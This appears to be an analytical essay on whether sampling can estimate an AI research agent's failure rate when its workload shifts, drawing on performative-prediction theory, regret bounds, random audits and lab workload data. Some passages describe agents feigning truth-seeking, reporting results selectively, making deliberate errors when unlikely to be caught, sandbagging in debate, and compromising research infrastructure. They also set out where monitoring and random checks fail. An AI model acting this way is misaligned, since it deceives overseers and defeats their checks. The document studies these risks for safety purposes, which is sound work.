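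If p rises by 0.1 every round, the stable model rises by 0.125 every round, and the retrained model ends up about 0.31 behind it. If p alternates between 0 and 2, each retraining fits the model to conditions that have just ended, so the model is always about 1.56 away from the stable one. Lee and Zrnic prove more generally that the total extra loss from retraining, compared with always deploying the current stable model, is at most proportional to the initial distance from the stable model plus the total distance the stable model travels.

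This suggests that a laboratory using research agents can weaken the feedback by continuing to set many of the tasks itself. If people set half of the tasks, the workload will still settle even if the other half is up to twice as sensitive to the agent as it otherwise could be. But this requires the laboratory's own priorities to change slowly, which they may not do in a fast-moving field.

### Above the threshold

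If ρ is above 1, probably no efficient general procedure can find a stable model, even one cleverer than plain retraining. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that once ρ is slightly above 1, finding even an approximately stable model is PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Computer scientists know of no efficient algorithm for that and doubt that one exists.

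The result holds even for squared loss and data that shift linearly with the model, as in the one-number case. With one unrestricted parameter, θ = 1 + 1.2θ is easy to solve and gives −5. The difficulty comes from having many parameters, each limited to a range. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove that any method based on repeated retraining can need exponentially many rounds. Efficient algorithms exist when ρ exceeds 1 by a very small margin, which shrinks as the required accuracy increases.

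These are worst-case results, so a particular workload with strong feedback may still settle, but a laboratory cannot count on finding a stable agent by searching harder. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid the barrier by letting the learner choose at random among several models, though the individual models may be unstable.

### Making a workload easier to sample

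Nobody has measured ε for a research workload. Brown and colleagues concede that there is no clear way to verify in practice that the world responds to models by a fixed rule, let alone to measure how sensitive that rule is. The practical case therefore relies on choices a laboratory can make without knowing ε.

The laboratory can freeze the whole agent between tests, including the software around the model. Notes that agents write for later agents are harder to classify. Freezing them too takes away a useful memory, but if the laboratory lets them change, they become part of the history whose influence has to fade.

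The laboratory can also limit its predictions to the near future and repeat the test every week. A sample from this week may be a good guide to next week even if the workload will look quite different in a year.

Grouping tasks into broad kinds, such as debugging, also helps. If each kind's share of the workload persists and its failure rate stays about the same, testers can ignore the turnover of individual tasks. Testers need usage data to check whether the shares persist.

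A laboratory could look for signs of settling in its own log by checking whether the mix changes less after each retraining than after the one before. In the one-number case, the successive changes are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 when retraining converges, and 1, 1.2 and 1.44 when it does not. A real log would be noisier, and outside drift could hide the pattern or produce a similar one.

### Handing over work in small steps

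The laboratory can also control how quickly the agents' responsibilities grow. Suppose an agent fails 2.8% of its current tasks, and 5% of the next batch is unfamiliar while the rest has the same mix as before. Even if the agent fails every unfamiliar task, its overall failure rate cannot exceed 0.95 × 2.8% + 5%, or about 7.7%. This bound does not require a theory of how the agent generalises.

The limit is useful only if testing keeps up with the handover. After ten such batches without a new test, only 60% of the tasks resemble those in the original sample, and the failure rate could be anywhere from 1.7% to 41.8%. If the laboratory tests every batch before it adds the next, the uncertainty never grows beyond what one batch can add.

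Supporters of automated alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, make a similar argument about much larger tasks. They argue that if people can trust an agent with year-long research projects, there is little reason to expect it to stop following instructions on similar projects of that length. The agent then helps build a slightly more capable successor, which takes on slightly harder projects and helps build the next. On this argument, no generation faces a large distribution shift, and oversight grows with the work because more capable agents can also check more of it.

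*Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to*, an online essay, addresses the hardest step, which is moving from tasks that people can grade to tasks they cannot. It proposes training agents on questions where people can judge the method even if they do not know the answer, for instance by how well the agent updates on evidence and identifies uncertainties. Developers could test whether the training carries over by withholding alignment research published from 2020 to 2025 and checking how much of it the agents rediscover. The agents would also monitor each other for signs of worsening behaviour.

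The essay acknowledges that this fails if an agent is really pursuing something else, such as human approval. Such an agent would appear to seek the truth during training, but less and less as the two goals diverged. One critic replied that good average performance means very little if an agent can still make a few harmful mistakes, deliberate or not, when it is unlikely to be caught. A random sample of tasks could easily miss those mistakes.

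The risks of small steps also add up. If each handover to a successor had a 98% chance of going well, independently of the others, the chance of 35 in a row going well would be only 49%. Testing at every step can catch some failures, but only those the checkers can still recognise. A method that detects fabricated results in this year's projects may not help if next year's agents report real results selectively. That change might look very small when measured by the mix of tasks.

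### Stability with a high failure rate

An agent may still handle a settled workload badly. In the one-number case with ε = 1.2, a laboratory could force convergence by adding a penalty of θ²/2 to the loss, which discourages large values of θ. Each retraining then sets θ to (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5, which converges to 3.33. But the data for that model sit at 5, so the model is permanently wrong by 1.67. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that such penalties can remove the meaningful equilibria.

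Agents could similarly settle into a workload that consists mostly of repairing their own mistakes. That would be a reason not to rely on the agents, but their workload could still be sampled. Because the workload is stable, tests would reveal a high failure rate, and the laboratory could decide whether to accept it.

### Sampling before the workload settles

If testers sample too early, they may measure a failure rate well below the one the agent will eventually have. Brown and colleagues describe a population that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its new distribution every round. Suppose a research workload starts at 80% debugging and 20% experiment design, and each week moves 20% of the remaining way towards 40% debugging and 60% design. At the earlier failure rates of 1% for debugging and 10% for design, the overall rate rises from 2.8% towards 6.4%. A laboratory that pooled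 its tests from the first five weeks would expect to measure about 4.5%.

Defenders of sampling reply that the laboratory should use a shorter window. This reduces the error from drift but leaves fewer tests. The table compares three ways to predict the week 6 failure rate, which will be 5.5%.

| Tests used | Expected estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1 to 5, 200 tests a week | 4.5% | 0.7 points |
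| Week 5 only, 200 tests | 5.2% | 1.6 points |
| Week 5 only, 1,000 tests | 5.2% | 0.7 points |

With 200 tests a week, the shorter window predicts worse because its extra random error outweighs its lower bias. It predicts better only if the laboratory checks more tasks each week. Reweighting the pooled tests to match the mix of tasks in week 5 would remove most of the bias in this example, so the choice of window matters more when the tasks within each kind are getting harder.

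### Abrupt changes

The convergence theorems assume that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example where this assumption fails: every data point is 1 if the model's parameter θ is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. Retraining moves θ back and forth between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists.

Decisions based on a cut-off produce this kind of jump. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level, so a tiny difference in the prediction can change a student's prospects. A laboratory might hand experiment design to an agent once it scores 80% on a qualifying test. An improvement from 79.9% to 80.1% could then raise the share of design tasks from 20% to 60%. No finite sensitivity ε describes such a jump, because an arbitrarily small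 improvement can cause it.

The laboratory can remove this jump by phasing in the new work, but it has less control over jumps that come from the agent's abilities. An agent whose score on the old tasks hardly changes may still become just reliable enough to finish a long experiment without help. Its results may then need analysis, replication and follow-up, none of which appeared in its log before.

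A shorter window limits the damage from such a jump because old tasks drop out of the sample sooner, but even a short window cannot contain tasks that do not exist yet. After the jump, the laboratory has to either collect new evidence while the agent is already doing the new work or hold the work back until it has tested the agent. The time this takes depends on the length of the tasks. Running 1,000 tests without a failure, enough for the 0.3% limit, takes three and a half days at 288 five-minute runs a day. For year-long research projects, it would take a thousand agents a year, and the workload would have to stay much the same throughout.

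## The case that safety does not require a stable workload

A laboratory could deploy an agent early and keep checking its live work, instead of waiting for it to complete a thousand year-long test projects without error. Whenever the checks found errors, the laboratory would retrain the agent or take some tasks away from it. It would not have to predict the agent's future workload, but it would need to notice failures soon after they happened, and each failure would have to be small enough to recover from.

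### Decisions with low stakes

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made an argument of this kind in a post, *Low stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires, for example, that AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people.

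Under these conditions, a shift in the workload causes only a temporary loss. Suppose each shift leads to 50 extra failures before retraining catches up, and each failure wastes an hour of a researcher's time. Ten shifts in 10,000 tasks would then waste 500 hours, about three months of one person's work.

The argument is based on online learning, in which a learner makes a decision each round and updates as it goes. The learner's *regret* is its total loss minus that of the best single fixed model, chosen afterwards on the same data. A *no-regret* learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret approaches zero. If regret is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001 per round. This guarantee can hold for every possible sequence of data, which makes it attractive for a workload that nobody can predict.

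Christiano's goal is a total result that falls short of an aligned model's (one that acts as people intend) by at most a constant times

d × k × √T

where d is the most that one decision can cost, k is the number of decisions the agent makes before it can learn from the current one, and T is the total number of decisions. If the constant is 1 and k is 100, the bound after 10,000 tasks is 10,000d, which is no better than assuming that every task goes as badly as possible. After a million tasks it is a tenth of that worst case. With k at 5, the bound is already down to 5% of the worst case after 10,000 tasks, so fast retraining matters a great deal.

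The standard proof of such a bound requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, because anything the training method cannot find is also unavailable to the aligned model in the comparison. He also assumes that the training objective measures the value of each decision correctly. If it does not, he warns that things could still deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces" that people do not understand.

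### When no available model is good enough

Regret measures a learner only against the best fixed model in a chosen set. If that model would fail 30% of next year's tasks, a learner with an average regret of one percentage point may fail 31% of them. In an online discussion of these guarantees, one commenter asked what use they are if no model in the set can handle the future inputs. The reply was that someone has to argue separately that a good enough model exists.

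The commenter also pointed out that a good record does not prevent a bad run later. Suppose the bound allows a total regret of 1,000 failures and the agent has none yet. The agent could fail the next 1,000 tasks without violating the bound, even if the best fixed model would have completed all of them.

### A guarantee for any distribution map

Convergence to one stable model required the workload to respond only weakly to the agent. Farina and Perdomo remove this condition. In each round t, the learner deploys a model θₜ, receives a data point zₜ from the distribution D(θₜ) that the model produces, and updates. After T rounds, they form a mixture that picks one of the T models uniformly at random. They prove that no fixed model would beat this mixture, on the data the mixture produces, by more than the learner's regret divided by T. The mixture from any no-regret learner therefore approaches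 performative stability as T grows. The loss must be bounded and the learner's updates must be deterministic, but the distribution map can be anything, including one with abrupt jumps.

The proof compares the learner with an arbitrary fixed model θ*. In each round, it takes the learner's expected extra loss on fresh data and subtracts the extra loss on the data point that actually arrived:

Vₜ = E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ*)] − [ℓ(zₜ; θₜ) − ℓ(zₜ; θ*)], where z comes from D(θₜ)

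Everything before round t determines θₜ, and zₜ is then drawn at random from D(θₜ), so Vₜ is zero on average whatever happened earlier. These terms form a martingale difference sequence, like the winnings from a series of fair bets, so their sum is also zero on average. The learner's expected extra loss therefore equals its actual extra loss on average, and the actual extra loss per round is at most the regret divided by T. The proof does not assume that one round's distribution resembles the next. The regret bound holds even when an opponent chooses the data after seeing the model, so it also holds when the model's own deployment shapes the data.

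The same proof works if the data depend on every model deployed so far, as they would in a codebase that keeps the work of earlier agents. The conclusion is then that no single fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the sequence of data that actually occurred. Farina and Perdomo also extend the theorem to any number of learners who affect each other's data. If each learner has no regret on its own data, their joint mixture is stable. This would cover teams of agents that share code, if each team's retraining method had no regret.

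### Low regret with poor predictions

Farina and Perdomo return to the abrupt example that has no single stable model. In it, the outcome is 0 if the prediction exceeds 1/2 and 1 otherwise. The example also shows how little a stable mixture can guarantee. In a research setting, the prediction might be the chance that an agent's code will work. If the prediction is above 1/2, nobody reviews the code and it fails. Otherwise, a colleague repairs the code and it works.

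Suppose a learner starts at 0 and then always predicts the average of the outcomes so far.

| Round | Prediction | Outcome | Squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.444 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |

The outcomes alternate forever and the learner's predictions approach 1/2. Over 1,000 rounds, the learner's average loss is 0.253. The best fixed prediction for the same outcomes is 1/2, with an average loss of 0.25. The learner's total regret is therefore only about 3, even though its predictions are no more informative than a coin flip.

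A different learner could not have done better in this case, because every fixed prediction has a loss of at least 0.25 once deployed. In other cases one could, and Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases a stable solution has the highest possible loss on its own data. Stability alone therefore does not guarantee a laboratory a low failure rate.

Regret can also hide an avoidable mistake, because it scores every alternative on the data that the learner's own choices produced. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) gives an example in which a learner that starts with a particular bad action loses 1 in every later round whatever it does, and otherwise loses nothing. A learner that starts badly has zero regret, because switching actions later would not have helped. An agent that chose a poor data format on its first day and spent the year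 fixing conversion errors could have zero regret in the same sense.

Arora and colleagues propose *policy regret*, which compares the learner's loss with the loss it would have had if it had acted differently from the start. They prove that no learner can keep policy regret low in every environment where losses can depend on all past actions. If losses depend only on a fixed number of recent actions, a learner can repeat each action for longer than that and learn from its average loss. An algorithm with ordinary regret of √T then has policy regret of about T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is an increase from 1,000 to 10,000. Whether the method would work for research agents depends on how long old code and results keep affecting new tasks.

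### Random checks of live work

Continued checking can also measure the failure rate directly. Suppose reviewers check each finished task with a known probability q and count every failure they find as 1/q failures. Each real failure then adds q × 1/q = 1 to the count on average, so the expected count equals the true number of failures.

This holds for any workload, because the randomness comes from the choice of tasks to check. It also holds if q differs between tasks. A laboratory might check half of all experiment designs and 5% of debugging tasks, then count each failure found in a design as 2 and each failure found in debugging as 20. The main requirements are that the reviewers judge correctly, that every task has some chance of being checked, and that the agent cannot predict which tasks the reviewers will check.

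The estimate can be very imprecise. The table is based on 10,000 tasks, and the middle two columns assume that 100 of them failed. The last column gives the 95% upper limit on the number of failures if the reviewers find none. As in the zero-failure bound, this limit is the largest number of failures that would all escape the checks at least 5% of the time.

| Share of tasks checked | Expected failures found | Standard error of the estimated total | Upper limit if reviewers find none |
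|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 99 | 298 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 28 |
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 4 |

All of these figures describe past tasks. An agent with no failures in 10,000 tasks could fail all of the next 10,000 if the workload changed suddenly. However, the checks limit how long such a change is likely to go unnoticed. If reviewers check 10% of tasks, the agent will fail ten times on average before they catch a failure, counting the one they catch, and they have a 95% chance of catching one within the first 29. At 1%, those figures rise to 100 and 299. That delay may be acceptable for low-stakes work. The weighted failures can also serve as feedback for retraining, since Christiano's argument requires only an unbiased estimate of each decision's value.

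### Adjusting after each error

A laboratory may also want to hold an error rate near a chosen level while the workload changes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, do this for prediction intervals. Suppose an agent predicts the validation loss of each training run as an interval that should miss the true value 10% of the time. Ordinary conformal inference sets the width of the interval from past prediction errors, which works if past and future runs are exchangeable. The adaptive version also changes the miss rate it aims for, a, after every run:

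new a = old a + γ(α − err)

Here α is the 10% target, err is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size, which Gibbs and Candès set to 0.005. A miss lowers a by 0.0045, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises a by 0.0005, which narrows it. Nine hits cancel one miss, so a stays level only if one run in ten is a miss.

If a falls below 0, the interval becomes infinitely wide and cannot miss. If a rises above 1, the interval is empty and must miss. As a result, a can never leave the range from −γ to 1 + γ, which limits how far hits and misses can get out of balance. If a starts at 0.1, the miss rate over T runs differs from 10% by at most

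(0.9 + γ)/(γT) = 181/T

This is true of any sequence of runs, including one that changes in response to the predictions. But the limit shrinks slowly. After 1,000 runs it still allows a miss rate of 28%, and it reaches one percentage point only after 18,100 runs.

The method often adapts faster than this in practice. Gibbs and Candès predicted the volatility of 12 stocks and found that adaptive intervals stayed close to the 90% coverage target over two-year windows. Fixed intervals strayed far from the target for some stocks, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. *Green SARC* (2026) applies the method to predicting what AI agents' work will cost. Limits calibrated on short conversations covered 98.8% of cases in long ones instead of the targeted 90%, so the system rejected work needlessly. The adaptive method brought coverage back to 90.0%. Neither test used data that reacted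 to the predictions, as a research workload might.

A method can also have the correct long-run error rate and still do badly for a month. One that missed every run in January and none in the next nine months would still meet a 10% target. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on short-term coverage, but only under the added assumption that coverage changes smoothly with a. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) recomputes past prediction errors to adapt sooner, and keeps the long-run guarantee because the rule for updating a stays the same.

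Forcing the long-run miss rate very close to its target makes individual predictions worse, as Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) show in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. Even a method with a true miss rate of 10% would miss 1,000 of 10,000 independent runs, give or take about 30. Holding the count closer to 1,000 means changing intervals that were already correct. Gui and colleagues prove that limiting how far the count can stray from its target always slows learning on independent data if the limit is tighter than about √T, where T is the number of runs, but looser limits need not. The adaptive method with a constant step size imposes a tighter limit than this, so its intervals keep fluctuating even when the workload is stable.

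The same rule could decide how much of an agent's work people review. Here a would set how much work the laboratory accepts without review, and people would review everything whenever a is zero or below. Each unreviewed failure would lower a. If the target is 1%, a starts at 0.01, γ is 0.005 and reviewers catch every failure in the work they check, then at most 103 unreviewed failures can occur in 10,000 tasks, whatever the workload.

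This assumes that the laboratory promptly learns of every unreviewed failure, just as Gibbs and Candès assume that every outcome becomes known. If the laboratory instead checks only 1% of the unreviewed work and counts each failure it finds as 100, the limit rises to about 200 on average. One such finding would also lower a so far that people would have to review nearly all of the next 10,000 tasks, so the guarantee would hold mainly because the agent could do little without review.

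### Failures that cannot be undone

These methods respond to failures only after they happen, which may be too late if a single failure does lasting harm. If reviewers check 1% of tasks at random, they miss any particular failure 99% of the time. Even if they check the right task, the agent may already have deleted the only copy of a dataset or published a security flaw, and retraining can at most prevent a repeat.

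Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) formalize this objection in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. They point out that most regret guarantees assume that every mistake is recoverable and rely on trying all kinds of behaviour. In their model, each decision has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm, and the overall chance of avoiding it is the product of these probabilities.

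A low average risk is not enough when a single failure would be catastrophic. With a 1% risk on each of 10,000 tasks, the expected number of failures is 100. That would be a respectable regret for ordinary mistakes, but if each failure is a catastrophe, the chance of completing all 10,000 tasks without one is practically zero. A 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe would require a risk of about one in a million per task.

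The agent in this model can ask a mentor, who shows what they would do in the current situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in general, an agent must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. They also prove that the agent can do better if the mentor's way of choosing actions is learnable in the ordinary sense and an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. As the number of tasks grows, the agent can then ask less and less often while its total risk beyond the mentor's falls to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) also considers the total amount of irreversible damage, which suits cases with many smaller permanent losses.

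Neither condition requires a stable workload, since both allow new situations to depend on everything that has happened before. But if a third of tasks are always of a new kind, the agent may rarely meet a situation similar to one it has asked about, and might never be able to stop asking.

### Excluding or reviewing severe actions

Defenders of continued checking reply that a laboratory can make some severe actions impossible and have a person approve each of the others in advance, rather than rely on random checks to catch them. Suppose 50 of 10,000 tasks involve an action that could do lasting harm. Reviewing all 50, plus a random 1% of the rest, takes about 150 reviews. The random checks then have to deal only with mistakes that the laboratory can recover from.

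*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to an AI research agent inside a company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the datacentre, which limits how many harmful actions the agent can coordinate. Throughout, two copies of the model debate whether each action is right, and a simulated human judge picks the winner. The developers regularly retrain the agent on the results. The finished paper must pass several more debates before anyone uses it.

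Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the argument fails where a few errors can cause great harm, because retraining comes too late. They also do not think anyone can yet make a strong version of it, partly because no one knows how to ensure a model does not hold back its best arguments during training.

The laboratory can review every severe action individually only if it recognises them all. If its sorting overlooks 2% of them, one of the 50 goes through as ordinary work, and random checks at a 1% rate would almost certainly miss it. An offline datacentre is safer in this respect because it blocks outside actions that nobody thought to list. However, the research still has to leave the datacentre, and a false finding that a monitoring tool works could do serious harm if the laboratory relied on the tool.

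Repeated checks on the finished paper reduce this risk only if their mistakes are independent. If each debate misses a false claim 10% of the time, three independent debates would all miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if the judge tends to misjudge that kind of claim, all three may miss it every time. Buhl and colleagues are also looking for ways to catch errors that are harmless individually but harmful together, which reviewing each action separately would miss.

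## How fast the workload of AI research changes, and why

The faster the workload changes, the more often a laboratory has to repeat its tests. The main public evidence about the speed of change comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, both of which use their own agents for research. Their figures show large changes within months but give much less information about the causes.

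### Coding work at Anthropic in 2025

In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic*. It also analysed 200,000 transcripts from February and August of that year of staff using Claude Code, its coding agent. The best models at the time were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4. Newer models have long since overtaken them, so the study is better evidence of how fast a mix of tasks can change than of what the mix is now.

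Between February and August, the share of transcripts about new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%, and the share about code design or planning rose from 1.0% to 9.9%. Average task complexity also rose from 3.2 to 3.8, on a scale from 1 (basic edits) to 5 (weeks or months of expert work). Anthropic's example of a 3.2 is troubleshooting a Python import error, and its example of a 3.8 is building and optimising a caching system.

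Staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. This included interactive dashboards, tedious documentation and testing, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. An operational profile based on staff's work before Claude would leave out some of these tasks and give others too little weight. If testers sampled none of that 27% and the agent failed 2.8% of the rest, its overall failure rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 29.0%.

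The 27% is a rough figure. The responses were not anonymous, and about half came from people who answered a post in the company's Slack channels. These people may have been unusually keen on Claude.

### The error from using an old mix

If each transcript had a single label, the two increases would add up:

(36.9 − 14.3) + (9.9 − 1.0) = 31.5 points

At least 22.6% of the mix moved in six months, based on the increase in new features alone. Counting both increases would raise that minimum to 32%, after rounding, if each transcript had only one label. The shares would then total 100%, so the other kinds of task would have lost at least as much as these two gained. But Anthropic let a transcript carry several labels, so one transcript about planning a new feature could count towards both increases.

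Suppose a laboratory kept using the February mix to calculate the failure rate in August. If a fraction δ of the mix moved and the failure rate for each kind stayed the same, the error would be at most

δ × (highest failure rate − lowest failure rate)

It reaches this limit if all the work that moved went from the most reliable kind to the least reliable one.

| Share of the mix that moved | Largest error if failure rates run from 1% to 10% | Largest error if failure rates can be anything |
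|---|---|---|
| 22.6% | 2.0 points | 22.6 points |
| 31.5% | 2.8 points | 31.5 points |

With the earlier rates of 1% for debugging and 10% for experiment design, the estimate could therefore be 2.8% when the true rate is 4.8% or 5.6%. The error would be smaller if Claude handled the new work about as well as the old. It could also be larger, because both values of δ are minimums and other kinds of task may have replaced one another too.

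Reweighting would remove this error if the laboratory knew the failure rate for each kind. The rise in complexity suggests those rates may have changed too, although part of the rise could come from the larger share of planning and feature work.

A shift of 31.5 points in six months averages about 5 points a month. That is the size of one batch in the earlier example of a gradual handover, so monthly tests might keep up if the change was steady. Anthropic compared only two months, so the data don't show whether it was.

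The work that people in general do with Claude Code has changed at a similar pace. Anthropic found that over the seven months to April 2026, the share of sessions spent debugging fell by nearly half, while users turned more to running software, analysing data and writing documents. It also reported that fixing code made up 26% of sessions across the period. If the decline was steady, debugging fell from about 35% of sessions to about 17%. Most of these users are not AI researchers, but the fall is proportionally about as large as the one from 80% to 40% in the running example.

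### How much work Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, includes an R&D Automation Index for the company's own AI research and development. The index measures who does the work rather than what the work is.

The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that AI plays no part in the work at AL0 and works without a human in the loop at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. No work reached AL5.

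Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages and used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The rise could still be roughly right if the ratings exaggerated Claude's role equally in both months, but if the rating model or the records changed in between, that change could account for part of the rise.

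For testing, the low starting point matters more than the 26%. Unless the total amount of work shrank, at least 96% (25/26) of the work Claude led in August was beyond what it had led in February. A tester who sampled Claude-led tasks in February would have had very few to draw on, and little reason to think they represented the later ones.

The meaning of the rise also depends on whether Anthropic rated the same set of work in both months. Suppose staff did 100 units of work in February and Claude led none of it. In August they still do those 100 units themselves, but Claude leads another 35 that nobody would have attempted before. Claude then leads 35/135 of the work, or 26%, although staff have handed over none of their old tasks. If the set of work were fixed, the same 26% would mean that staff had handed over about a quarter of their old work.

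Mint and Business Today do not report which of these Anthropic measured. Anthropic's use of current work records suggests that the set of tasks can change, though weights based on a fixed list could keep it constant. A reader commenting on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects to such measures because having AI changes what work a company does.

Outsiders can check little of this. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used privileged access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

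### The change at OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on both what its agents do and how much they do. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) sorts the output of OpenAI researchers' coding agents using Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks, which covers six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating.

In January 2026, most of the output went into research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a very small part. OpenAI counted tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so one long monitoring job can outweigh many small bug fixes. A tester who wants the probability of each kind of task would need to count tasks instead.

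The amount of work grew quickly too. Before June, OpenAI's agents worked fewer hours in total than its research staff. By mid-August, the agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human labour.

The agents' success rates also changed, generally rising from January to July at several levels of difficulty, measured by how long a task would take a person. A failure rate from January would therefore have been too high by July, even if the mix of tasks had stayed the same. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may include many of the research results that are hardest to judge. People also stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, so these rates describe agents with human help.

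### What the figures reveal about causes

None of these data sets separates outside causes, people's choices about delegation and self-induced shift. Each contains signs of at least one of them.

OpenAI's researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any other month since the company's records began in January 2025. The company links this to greater use of its agents but notes that its computing power has also grown significantly. More computing power would have meant more experiments to monitor and analyse even if the agents had not changed.

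At Anthropic, part of the shift could come from a change in who used Claude Code. In August 2025, building new features made up 54.6% of use by the team that helps train Claude, and much of this was running extra experiments. Non-technical staff used it mostly for debugging (51.5%). If the training team's share of all transcripts grew, feature work would rise even if no team changed its habits. Anthropic acknowledges that the shift may reflect how teams adopted the tool.

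The clearest sign of delegation is the growth in technical help from agents at OpenAI. While agents did more of this work, researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for support, and one team stopped holding its help sessions. People used to do this work, so much of the increase is probably existing tasks moving to agents. Similarly, many of Anthropic's staff said they gave Claude simple tasks at first and harder ones as they came to trust it. They also changed which design work they kept for themselves as the models improved.

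There is less direct evidence that AI agents change their own workload. Some Anthropic staff spent more time on tasks when they used Claude, and they generally said this was because they had to debug and clean up its code or work to understand it. Claude's output had thus created more work, but Anthropic did not measure how much.

Claude now writes most of the code that later tasks at Anthropic are about. Its share of the code merged there rose from the low single digits before February 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck as a result. If Anthropic gives more of that reviewing to agents, the agents will have helped create a new part of their own workload.

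Still, the share of code Claude wrote does not measure self-induced shift. Suppose a codebase written by people doubles in size and Claude writes 80% of the new half. Claude has written 40% of the whole, and if bugs are equally common throughout, 40% of debugging tasks are about its code. But people might have written similar code with similar bugs, so the share of debugging that exists because of Claude could be much lower than 40%. That share would be higher if people would never have written most of that code.

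Several causes combined to change OpenAI's workload within a week in August 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. On 7 August, it placed further restrictions on its Astra model because of early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. The amount for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. By these figures, the Astra-class share of that computing power dropped from about 25% to 11%.

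The agents' own actions prompted the July restrictions, and Astra's abilities prompted those in August, although a log would show an abrupt change caused by a management decision. The figures describe computing power rather than agents' tasks, but they show that a research programme can change course between one weekly test and the next.

### How a study could separate the causes

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes that companies track measures such as capital's share of research spending. This share would show how far machines had replaced labour, but it could rise for any of the three reasons, and separating them would require an experiment.

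The first step is to record which earlier output led to each task. Version-control software already stores who wrote each line, so testers can often trace a bug to the agent or person responsible. For a follow-up experiment, whoever creates the task would have to name the result that prompted it. These links cannot show whether a similar task would have arisen without that earlier output.

To measure how much the agents' own work changes the workload, the laboratory needs a comparison codebase that the agents do not edit. Agents would attempt tasks in temporary copies, and the laboratory would score their work and then discard it. People would write all the code that stays. Library updates and new hardware would affect both this codebase and the one the agents edit, but only the second would accumulate the agents' work.

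The laboratory would also have to keep the agent version fixed, including its tools and notes. Otherwise, a better model might change both the code the agent writes and the tasks people give it. Finally, some teams would need a fixed rule for which requests go to agents, so that growing trust in the agents could not change the mix of tasks they receive.

The table shows how the results might look, with invented numbers that add up to the running example. Every team uses the same agent version, and experiment design starts at 20% of the agents' tasks on each team.

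| Who writes the code that stays | Who decides what to delegate | Design share at the end | Difference from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Fixed rule | 25% | 5 points above the start, from outside causes |
| Agents and people | Fixed rule | 45% | 20 points, from the agents' output |
| Agents and people | Managers | 60% | 15 points, from delegation |

The division is approximate. Managers may delegate more design because the agents' results have raised new questions, in which case the last 15 points partly depend on the agents' output. The comparison will also understate the agents' effect if people in the first group read about an experiment that agents ran in the second and start the same follow-up work.

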